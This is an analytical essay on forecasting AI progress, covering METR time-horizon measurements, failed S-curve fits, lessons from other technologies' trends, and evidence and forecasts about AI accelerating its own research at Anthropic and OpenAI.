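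These results don't show how fast AI is improving, however. People hear much less about the problems AI fails to solve than about those it solves, so there is no success rate to compare from year to year. Mathematical proofs are also among the easiest kinds of intellectual work to verify, so the results show how much AI can achieve when someone can check the answer, but not how well it does when nobody can.

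### Work that is hard to check

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. Most jobs are messier, and METR found that models did worse on messier tasks. Their performance also dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. In another METR study, software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench, a popular programming benchmark. Human programmers often have to revise their first version too, so a rejected change may still be useful after revision.

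The hardest well-defined tasks still require some judgment. In June, METR saw Mythos 5 occasionally misread subtle instructions and, on an open-ended research task, choose poor measures of success. By the autumn, METR (2026) considered Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than an earlier Anthropic model on tasks with checkable answers, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

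The November update included direct tests of judgment. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kapoor, who argues that AI will spread slowly, welcomed the new tasks and said the results did not surprise him.

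Models are improving at this kind of work as well. Faisal reports that a year earlier every model was "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations, but Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above" it. The tasks are too few and the grades too coarse to calculate a doubling time. It would be a mistake to assume either that judgment improves as fast as programming or that this year's failures are permanent.

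### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) looks for weaknesses in AI models using 544 questions that are easy for people. Kelly and colleagues built them from questions that at least one model had answered wrongly. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to answer correctly every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, their average fell to 86%. Kelly and colleagues conclude that ordinary benchmarks measure the most a model can do and don't show how badly it can fail.

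The lower score could result from occasional errors without any deep defect. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get five answers in a row right 86% of the time (0.97⁵). But even small error rates matter when an agent is meant to work for long without supervision.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. METR's tasks are mostly software work, so a longer time horizon provides little information about this weakness. However, the exam is deliberately made up of questions that models have gotten wrong, so its failure rate is not a good estimate of how often they fail on everyday questions.

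### What happens inside OpenAI

Companies that build AI can see how it performs on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated how often agents completed the research tasks that its staff gave them. In October, agents working unaided succeeded on 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

A single time horizon doesn't show how much agents' success varies with the type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

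Two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The announcement and the 46% success rate can both be accurate, because an agent may finish some tasks that take days and still fail at half of those that take an afternoon. But somebody who read only the September announcement would probably have expected a much higher rate.

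### Ramez Naam's challenge

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) used these company figures to challenge the best-known charts of AI progress. He compared the length of tasks AI can do in real research at OpenAI and Google with the length the charts imply. At an 80% success rate, Faisal reports, the task length was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google.

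METR had not published horizons for all the relevant models, so Naam converted the models' scores on Epoch AI's index into time horizons. These horizons were 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. The original *AI 2027* scenario was off by a factor of more than 100 for both companies. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the scenario or an extension of METR's chart would predict.

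In an addendum, Naam answers three objections of quite different strength: the index may be a poor basis for the comparison, Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies he examined, and some of the tasks may have been impossible.

The conversion from the index looks reasonable for OpenAI. Naam's ratio implies an 80% horizon of nearly nine hours for OpenAI's model (16 minutes × 33). A model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, roughly what METR's November update found, would have an 80% horizon of about seven hours if its success rate fell with task length as GPT-5's did. The two estimates are close, so replacing the index with METR's own measurements would not remove most of the gap.

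It is harder to say whether Anthropic is far ahead, because it has not published comparable figures and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was published with most of its key evidence redacted. Even if Anthropic is ahead, that would not make Naam's figures for OpenAI and Google wrong.

The objection about impossible tasks matters more. A benchmark designer removes tasks that nobody can do, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug that doesn't exist or pursue an idea that can't work. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent must succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With GPT-5's slope, these impossible tasks would cut the measured 80% horizon by a factor of 5.5, but the 50% horizon by only about a third. If 20% of tasks were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon. Naam's choice of an 80% success rate therefore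 makes his result very sensitive to the quality of the tasks.

Naam's comparison also mixes times from two different groups of people. METR times people who are new to a task, while a company's researchers already know their own code and data. If a job takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes but would take a qualified newcomer 80, a fifth of Naam's gap is real in METR's terms and the rest comes from timing different people. Nobody has published the figures needed to make this correction for OpenAI's tasks.

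### The same data at a 50% success rate

OpenAI's success rates allow a rough check of Naam's argument at the 50% level. If agents succeed on 80% of 16-minute tasks and 46% of 2.8-hour tasks (the middle of the two-to-four-hour range on a logarithmic scale), METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours. The corresponding figure on METR's suite is around 40 hours, or 18 times as long. That large gap still supports Naam's main point that nobody should read METR's horizon as the length of real job that AI can do, though it is only about half as large as the gap he found at 80%.

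Success on real research tasks at OpenAI rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. If the slope of the curve stayed the same, the 50% horizon on those tasks grew about fivefold in seven months, doubling every three months. With GPT-5's steeper slope, the doubling time would be 3.8 months. Either way, progress on these tasks seems to have kept pace with METR's doubling time of 3.6 months.

This calculation rests on two success rates from one company, and researchers may have changed what they delegated as they learned what agents were good at. It is also compatible with Naam's finding of slow growth at 80% if agents are getting better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. METR's benchmark does not show that pattern, since its 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, but Narayanan's team found something like it, with accuracy rising much faster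 than reliability.

A forecast based on tests can still be useful for real work, even if the gap between the two is large, as long as the gap stays the same size. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap amounts to about five doublings, so AI would reach any given time horizon on real work about 18 months after reaching it on the benchmark. If the gap keeps widening, the delay will grow, and a date read off METR's chart will be wrong by more each year. OpenAI could help show whether the gap is widening by publishing success rates every few months for each length and type of task, excluding impossible tasks.

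## Whether past data can show that a plateau is coming

Predicting a date from METR's chart makes sense only if the line keeps rising, and it isn't obvious that measurements taken during a rise can show where it will stop.

### Many ceilings fit the same early data

A quantity on an S-curve that has reached 10% of its ceiling grows 10% more slowly than a pure exponential. Estimating the ceiling requires measuring this small slowdown and dividing by it, which greatly magnifies any error.

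Suppose a researcher finds that growth has slowed by 5%, give or take 4 percentage points. The quantity is then between 1% and 9% of its ceiling, so the ceiling could be anywhere from about 11 to 100 times the present level. If the margin were 5 points, the data would also be consistent with having no ceiling.

Two S-curves both start at 1 and double every year at first, but one has a ceiling of 1,000 and the other 10,000. By year 5, they have reached 31.0 and 31.9. METR's measurements are far too imprecise to separate curves that close. On its original tasks, METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 138 minutes, with a 95% interval from 68 to 281. One reason METR gives for not fitting an S-curve is that when only the left side is available, small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes" (ceilings).

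### A fitted plateau

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to data on the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art when released, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR had said that an S-curve would put the inflection point far in the future, but Ge and colleagues estimated that it had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

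Their S-curve also fit the data much more closely than METR's exponential. Its mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps in minutes between the curve and METR's estimates, was 27, compared with 340 for the exponential. These correspond to typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes.

The comparison is less informative than it looks, because the two curves were fitted to minimise different errors. METR minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for short and long horizons. Ge and colleagues minimised errors in minutes, so the longest horizons almost entirely determine the fit. Missing GPT-5's 138 minutes by 20% adds about 760 to the sum of squared errors. Predicting 20 seconds for GPT-2, whose horizon was about 2 seconds, adds less than 0.1, although that prediction is ten times too high.

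An S-curve fitted to time horizons in minutes can therefore be far off for the early models with almost no increase in its total error. The best-fitting curve with its inflection point at 6 June 2025 gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 20 seconds, though METR measured more than 5 minutes, and gives GPT-2 less than a thousandth of a second.

METR's exponential also scored badly, mainly because it underestimated four models released in 2025: o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. These account for more than nine-tenths of its squared error. For GPT-5, for example, it gives about 93 minutes, which is 45 minutes too low. A large error in this direction suggests that growth had sped up and is hardly evidence of a plateau.

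A fairer comparison would fit every curve to values in minutes. The first and last scores below come from Ge and colleagues, and the middle two are calculated from METR's published estimates for the same 15 models.

| Curve | What the fit minimises | Ceiling | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's exponential | Error in logarithms | None | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Exponential | Error in minutes | None | about 70 | 8 minutes |
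| S-curve | Error in minutes | Set at 10 hours | about 50 | 7 minutes |
| Ge and colleagues' S-curve | Error in minutes | about 3.5 hours | 27 | 5 minutes |

Most of the exponential's disadvantage disappears when it is fitted with the same aim as the S-curve. The S-curve still fits slightly better, which is expected because it has three adjustable numbers and the exponential has two. Making the S-curve's ceiling almost three times as high increases the error by about 2 minutes and moves the inflection point from June 2025 to the spring of 2026. That difference in error is too small to favor either ceiling, since METR's interval for GPT-5 alone spans more than three and a half hours.

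Progress may also appear to slow once models pass the easy stretch that Fithian found in METR's scale, between 2 and 30 minutes, even if their underlying ability improves at a constant pace.

### Base ability times reasoning ability

Ge and colleagues did not rest their case on the single S-curve. They also proposed a reason for growth to slow, which is more than most curve-fitters offer. In their second model, a language model's horizon is the product of two abilities:

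horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

The base term represents what a model gains from its size, its training text and ordinary further training. The reasoning term represents what it gains from the training that turns it into a reasoning model. This kind of training began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, and the term is zero for models without it. Each term follows its own S-curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes.

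They multiply the terms because reasoning greatly improves a strong model but barely helps a weak one. In their account, base ability drove the early growth and then flattened because further scaling became too expensive, while reasoning kept the total rising. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The total levels off unless another advance of similar importance follows.

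This fit has a mean squared error of 204, compared with 2,875 when both terms grow exponentially. The simple S-curve has a much lower error of 27, despite having fewer adjustable numbers. Ge and colleagues warn that these errors are not strictly comparable, because they fitted the more complex curve to the models' success on individual tasks.

They also proved a theorem about the product of k S-curves with the same growth rate and evenly spaced inflection points. Before the first inflection point, the product grows exponentially at k times the rate of a single curve. It then slows as one curve after another levels off, and after the last inflection point it is at least a quarter of its ceiling.

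If three components each double every year, their product grows eightfold a year. Its growth slows to fourfold a year when one component levels off and to twofold when a second does, and it stops when the third does. The product grows rapidly for a long time, but its line on a logarithmic chart becomes less steep each time a component levels off.

METR's trend line got steeper around 2024. The theorem can't explain that, because it assumes all components are present from the start. The fitted model can, because reasoning switches on partway through. But once new components can arrive, future progress depends on how many more are coming, which the theorem doesn't address. Kurzweil's chain of S-curves has the same gap, since he assumes that each curve will have a successor, while Ge and colleagues work out what happens if no more arrive.

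Ge and colleagues acknowledge that data alone cannot rule out either view and that continued exponential growth is plausible. They leave the question of whether to expect another breakthrough to people who know the field. They say their aim is to show that existing forecasts are fragile. They also ask for later checks of which curve predicted better, and there is now enough data to make one.

### What later models did

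Ge and colleagues never state the ceiling of their simple S-curve, but we can estimate it roughly because an S-curve is halfway to its ceiling at the inflection point. The best models released on either side of the inflection date, 6 June 2025, were o3, at 94 minutes, and Grok 4, at 109, so the ceiling should be around 200 minutes. A fit to all 15 models gives about 214 minutes, or three and a half hours. If that were right, no later model would complete half of the four-hour tasks in METR's suite.

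Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model to pass the ceiling. METR estimated the model's horizon at 289 minutes on the same original tasks and published the estimate in December 2025, seven weeks before the date on Ge and colleagues' preprint. This single result is weak evidence, though, because the interval around the estimate ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes and so included the ceiling.

METR measured later models on its revised suite, which gives longer horizons for recent models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% on that suite, and raising the ceiling by the same proportion puts the ceiling at about five and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.6 was well above that, at about 12 hours, though its wide interval only just reaches down to the raised ceiling. In May, The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reported that METR had estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos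 Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Faisal reports that by November GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take about a working week.

The simple S-curve was wrong by a factor of about seven within a year of the last model in its data, even with its ceiling raised. The alternative curve with a 10-hour ceiling would also have failed. Errors in METR's human completion times could not explain either failure, because an error that shifted all horizons would shift the ceiling along with the later measurements.

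The model with separate base and reasoning terms left more room for growth. Ge and colleagues say its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, when that curve, extended from the same 15 models, reaches roughly five hours. Both terms would then be past their inflection points and more than halfway to their ceilings. Neither could double again, so their product could not grow fourfold and would stay below 20 hours, about half of what METR reported in November.

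Recent data also count against its explanation of why growth would slow. It placed the inflection point for base ability in late 2024, but OpenAI's pretraining loss, probably the most direct public measure of base ability, has fallen much faster since early 2026.

On 9 June 2026, three days after the projected inflection point for reasoning, METR described Claude Mythos 5 as "a roughly on-trend capability advancement". This is weaker evidence against the model than it seems, because growth per month is highest at an inflection point and a slowdown would have become visible only some months later.

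These misses refute two particular curves. They don't show that the horizon has no ceiling, because an S-curve refitted to the November data could have a higher ceiling and a later inflection point, and the measurements again couldn't rule it out. They also don't refute the claim that progress would level off without another breakthrough, because a defender could say that the breakthrough came in 2026. To make that claim testable, its supporters would have to specify in advance what counts as a breakthrough.

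An apparent plateau can be temporary, as OpenAI's models show. METR estimated a time horizon of 6 hours 34 minutes for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, 6 hours 30 minutes for GPT-5.3-Codex in February, and 5 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.4 in March. Anyone following only OpenAI would have seen no growth for three months, but GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 11 hours 18 minutes in June.

### How extrapolation has done elsewhere

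Since the METR data cannot settle the matter, we can look at how often simple trends have held for other technologies. Nagy, Farmer, Bui and Trancik (2013) tested this in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, using cost and production data for 62 technologies, including chemicals, electronics and energy equipment. They used hindcasting: for each past year, they fitted a rule to the data available by then and compared its forecast with what happened next.

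Wright's law was the most accurate of the six rules tested. The aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed it in 1936 after studying the cost of building aeroplanes. It holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. A generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, was nearly as accurate.

The two rules performed almost equally well because production tended to grow exponentially too. If cumulative production doubles every three years, a 20% fall in cost per doubling is also a 20% fall every three years, so past data can't show whether experience or the passage of time caused it. The rules' predictions differ only when production growth changes. If the doubling takes six years instead, Wright's law predicts that costs will fall half as fast, while the generalised Moore's law predicts that they will keep falling at the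 same rate.

AI forecasts have the same weakness. Spending, computing power and capability have all grown quickly at the same time, so a chart of capability against time can't show how much of the trend would continue if spending stopped growing.

Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, worked out how wrong such forecasts are likely to be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it moves by a constant average amount, the drift, plus a random shock that can go either way, and the next year starts from wherever it ended up. In the simplest version, the standard error of a forecast of log cost is

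s · √(τ + τ²/m)

Here s is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, τ is the number of years ahead being forecast, and m is the number of yearly changes in the record. The first term under the square root comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from not knowing the true drift, and it grows with the square of τ because the same error repeats every year. Their full formula also allows a shock in one year to carry over into the next, which makes the errors larger. When they tested it on 53 technologies, the hindcasting errors matched its predictions well.

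Suppose a product now costs $100, its cost has fallen by an average of 10% a year for 30 years, and the yearly shocks are about 15%. The central forecast for ten years from now is $35. The standard error is 0.15 × √(10 + 100/30), or 0.55 on the logarithmic scale, so the 95% interval is a factor of 2.9 either way, from $12 to $102. The upper end is just above today's cost, so 30 years of data can't quite rule out that the cost will not fall at all.

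METR's record is much shorter. The longest horizon METR had measured for any released model rose from 2 seconds at the end of 2019 to 6 hours 34 minutes at the end of 2025, an average of about 2.3 doublings a year, with a standard deviation of about 1.25. Putting these six yearly changes into the simple formula gives the following forecasts from the end of 2025.

| Forecast for the end of | Central estimate | 95% interval |
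|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 31 hours | 5 to 200 hours |
| 2028 | 700 hours | 20 to 26,000 hours |

The working week that METR reported in November 2026 is close to the first central estimate. The second interval, from half a week of work to about 13 years, is so wide that it is almost useless, and its low end would require progress to have stopped already. Six changes are a very small sample, and much of the spread comes from 2021, a year for which METR has no new record. Still, anyone who gives a narrow range for 2028 must be relying on something besides the trend.

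The same noise would make a real slowdown take longer to recognize. If the recent pace of 3.3 doublings a year halved, the drop would take a little over two years of measurements to reach twice its standard error. More frequent measurements could shorten the wait, but only if their errors were small and independent.

The broader record suggests that a trend is a decent guide to the next few years, with errors that grow in a predictable way. The record probably makes trends look somewhat more reliable than they are, because people compile long cost records mainly for technologies that succeeded, and Farmer and Lafond left out those that had not clearly been improving. Most of the costs in these studies also fell far more slowly than METR's horizon has risen, so nobody has tested the method on growth anywhere near tenfold a year. And a random walk with constant drift has no ceiling, so when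 a technology reaches a hard limit, the formula will treat several flat years as random variation around a continuing trend.

### Trends that stopped

Processor clock speed, the number of cycles a chip runs each second, is an example of a long trend that hit such a limit. Intel's 8080 ran at 2 million cycles a second in 1974, and its Pentium 4 reached 3.8 billion in 2004. That is a 1,900-fold increase in 30 years, or a doubling every two years and nine months. Another 20 years at that pace would have brought speeds to almost 600 billion. In 2024 Intel's fastest desktop chip reached 6.2 billion, in short bursts.

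Chip speeds up to 2004 gave little sign that a plateau was coming, but the heat chips produced did. For decades, engineers had lowered the voltage as they shrank transistors, which kept the power used per square centimetre roughly constant. Around 90 nanometres they could no longer lower it much, because too much current leaked through transistors that were switched off. In 2001 Patrick Gelsinger, then Intel's chief technology officer, warned that on existing trends chips would have the power density of a nuclear reactor by 2005 and of a rocket nozzle by 2010. Gelsinger was also extrapolating, but he used a quantity with a known limit, so he could estimate when the trend in speed would have to break.

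Airliners stopped getting faster for a different reason. The Douglas DC-3 cruised at about 330 kilometres an hour in 1936, and the Boeing 707 at about 900 in 1958. Airliners still fly at about that speed. If they had kept improving at the earlier rate, they would now fly at around 20,000 kilometres an hour. But drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, so going faster burns much more fuel, and many countries banned supersonic flight over land because of the noise.

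Concorde showed that the limit was mainly economic. It carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but too few people would pay for it, and no airline has flown a supersonic service since. Even a perfect record of aircraft speeds up to 1958 would not have shown how much fuel would cost in the 1970s or whether the public would tolerate sonic booms.

Wider progress continued in both cases, just as mechanical power kept improving after steam. Chip makers put several processors on each chip, and airlines made flying much cheaper and safer at the same speed.

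A warning like Gelsinger's is also possible for AI. Limits on training time, electricity and spending point to slower growth in the inputs before or around 2030. They don't establish a ceiling for the time horizon, because better algorithms may offset some of that slowdown, but they are a more specific reason to expect slower progress than any bend fitted to METR's chart so far.

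## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Limits on chips, power and money would matter less if AI could do the research that makes models better. Better models would do more research and produce still better models, and the growth rate could rise without anyone hiring more people. AI researchers call this recursive self-improvement. It is the best argument so far for expecting acceleration in the strict sense, but it could also produce only a one-time gain.

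### When feedback accelerates and when it fades

Economists often describe the growth rate of a technology as a product:

growth rate = research effort × research productivity

Let A be the quality of AI software, meaning how much it can do with a given amount of computing. As A rises, effort can rise too, because the same chips can run more AI researchers of a given ability. Productivity tends to fall, because people (and machines) make the easy discoveries first. If effort grows in proportion to A^a and productivity shrinks in proportion to A^(−b), then

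growth rate ∝ A^(a − b)

Progress accelerates when a is larger than b and slows when it is smaller. When they are equal, growth is a steady exponential.

Suppose software quality takes 12 months to double at first, and each doubling also doubles research effort. If each doubling cuts research productivity by 30%, the growth rate rises by a factor of 1.4 (2 × 0.7), and the next doubling takes 8.6 months. If it cuts productivity by 60%, the growth rate falls to 0.8 of what it was (2 × 0.4), and the next doubling takes 15 months.

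| Doubling | Productivity falls 30% | Productivity falls 50% | Productivity falls 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 8.6 | 12 | 15 |
| 3rd | 6.1 | 12 | 18.8 |
| 4th | 4.4 | 12 | 23.4 |
| 5th | 3.1 | 12 | 29.3 |
| All five | 34 | 60 | 98 |

With the 30% fall, the formula predicts infinitely many doublings within 42 months, so some limit it leaves out must slow progress before then. With the 60% fall, progress slows even though AI does more research after every doubling. Evidence that AI helps with AI research therefore can't show whether progress will speed up or slow down unless we also measure how fast ideas get harder to find.

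The economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Moore's law looked steady only because the industry kept increasing its research effort exponentially.

This figure, which sceptics often cite, weakens the feedback argument less than it seems to. Density doubled about 21 times over that period, so research productivity fell by only about 13% per doubling. If research effort had also doubled each time, Moore's law would have accelerated sharply. However, Bloom and colleagues found much steeper declines elsewhere, including in the US economy as a whole. AI software also has no record nearly as long.

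The other difficulty is that researchers also need compute for experiments. In Tadepalli's model of software progress, doubling research labour while that compute stays fixed raises output only 1.46-fold. Combined with a 30% fall in productivity, that multiplies the growth rate by 1.02, so the acceleration in the table almost disappears. Better software helps by reducing the compute each experiment needs, but researchers need larger experiments to improve larger models.

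### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence from inside a company is METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working there from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

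METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, using Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Different choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

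When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Epoch AI's own index, which covers public models, has risen at a steady pace since 2024. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone looking only at public models could see an unchanged pace apart from one jump at Claude Mythos. The acceleration is much clearer in Anthropic's unreleased models, but outsiders can't test them.

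A doubling in the pace of AI progress would not prove that AI caused it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the growth of its index jumped by 90% earlier, in April 2024, at roughly the time that reasoning models arrived and the use of reinforcement learning increased. A new training method can apparently produce a speedup as large as the one METR measured.

METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. Researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" in AI's ability to work alone on the most important parts of model training. METR concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to this work without people.

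Readers can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR reports that Anthropic said these details could help its rivals speed up. Lorica writes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but the analysis behind that finding is also redacted. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety.

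METR disclosed these restrictions and reported that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the process. It had good reason to be careful, and its central estimate deserves more weight than a company's own announcement. But the public evidence that Anthropic's progress has sped up is much stronger than the public evidence that AI is the main cause.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

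One way to test METR's estimate is to ask what it implies about people's daily work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI must speed up researchers by much more than it speeds up overall progress. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see its unredacted version.

She argues that overall progress comes partly from training compute, which AI did not speed up, so any acceleration has to come entirely from software progress. Researchers also need compute for experiments, so extra labour raises software progress less than proportionally. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour has to grow by the square of the speed-up in software progress.

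The growth rates given earlier, fivefold a year for compute and sixfold for algorithms, allow a rough calculation. METR's central estimate of 1.9 implies that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72. At the low end of METR's range, 1.3, the same share would give 1.24.

| Overall progress due to AI | Required software progress | Required research labour |
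|---|---|---|
| 1.24 times as fast | 1.5 times as fast | 2.1 times as much |
| 1.7 times as fast | 2.3 times as fast | 5.4 times as much |
| Twice as fast | 2.9 times as fast | 8.4 times as much |

If algorithms matter more than these industry-wide growth rates imply, as Kaplan suggests, less labour is needed. In the extreme case where all progress came from software, doubling progress would take four times the labour. Cotra's own range is four to nine times, which she raises to about ten to account for ideas becoming harder to find during several months of faster progress.

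Ten times the labour means researchers do everything ten times as fast, including reading, thinking and deciding what to try. Cotra points out that Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12 times from internal models, which is surprisingly close to that figure. Other estimates are much lower. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Mythos, put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times. Kwa inferred only that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output by the second quarter.

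Self-reports are weak evidence of such a speed-up, as METR's first trial of programmers showed. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report, and criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions. METR also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

The lower estimates of researchers' gains fit the bottom of METR's range better than the middle. The bottom of the range would also match the speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times that, according to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for this year. But the lower estimates are older, and much more capable models have come out since. A jump from twofold to tenfold within half a year would be extraordinary, though nobody outside the company can rule it out.

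Faster growth in experiment compute could explain part of the gap, and Tadepalli concludes that research compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. With his exponents, making software progress 2.9 times as fast takes about 6.9 times the labour. If Anthropic also had twice the experiment compute expected from its old trend, it would need only 3.9 times the labour. METR's public statement rules out faster growth in training compute, which is separate from experiment compute.

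### How Anthropic decided that it had met its threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for what it calls dramatically accelerated progress. As Cotra summarises the July 2026 version, the threshold is met only if the company observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from more compute or other inputs.

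In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up AI development significantly, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

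Within days, the company went from telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold to writing, on 10 November, that it had met it. It justified this by its general pace of progress and the abilities it expected later models to have, not by anything its existing models had already done. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the two statements are compatible, because Anthropic was assessing only Mythos 5.2 in the documentation but was looking ahead to later research when it said it had met the threshold.

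Anthropic's decision therefore reflects a forecast. It is good evidence of what well-informed people at the company expect, but it adds little to METR's measurement of what has already happened.

### Forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher

METR's estimate persuaded the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, to move its forecasts earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By their definition, this is roughly when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%. As recently as August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, had put the chance of such a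 researcher before 2029 at 50%.

They used several methods, most of which extend some recent trend.

| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Extend AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the rising share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend how much each point on Epoch AI's index adds to research speed | July or December 2027 |
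| Extend staff reports of how much AI helps, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's own model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The group's model simulates how automation changes the pace of research. Before METR's report, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. Lifland and colleagues kept only the few runs that matched and recorded when those runs reached a superhuman researcher. This is a legitimate way to learn from a surprise, but it makes the predicted date depend heavily on the 1.7 figure. When they also required the model to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later.

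Most of the methods rely on recent data from one company and on METR's interpretation of it, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. If AI's true contribution is closer to 1.24, several of the dates would move later together. The straight-line forecast has the advantage of not requiring further acceleration. But it extrapolates the trend in research taste, the ability with the weakest measurements, and METR's tests in the same month found that AI was still poor at designing evaluations.

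Nine months earlier, Kwa had forecast 99% automation of AI research in about 2032, using a simpler model based on the AI Futures Project's, according to METR's *Notes*. The dates aren't directly comparable, because 99% automation is a different milestone from a superhuman researcher, but the change gives some idea of how sensitive such models are to their inputs. This sensitivity is no reason to assume that 2027 is too early, since the AI Futures Project's recent error was to expect too little acceleration.

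### Work that more thinking cannot shorten

The calculation with Tadepalli's exponents assumes that extra labour can always make up for scarce compute, although with diminishing returns. Ten times the labour gives about 3.5 times the software progress, and a hundred times gives about 12.6. In a real laboratory, labour may not replace compute so easily. If researchers spend a third of a project waiting for a training run that nobody can shorten, even doing the rest of the work instantly would make the project only three times as fast.

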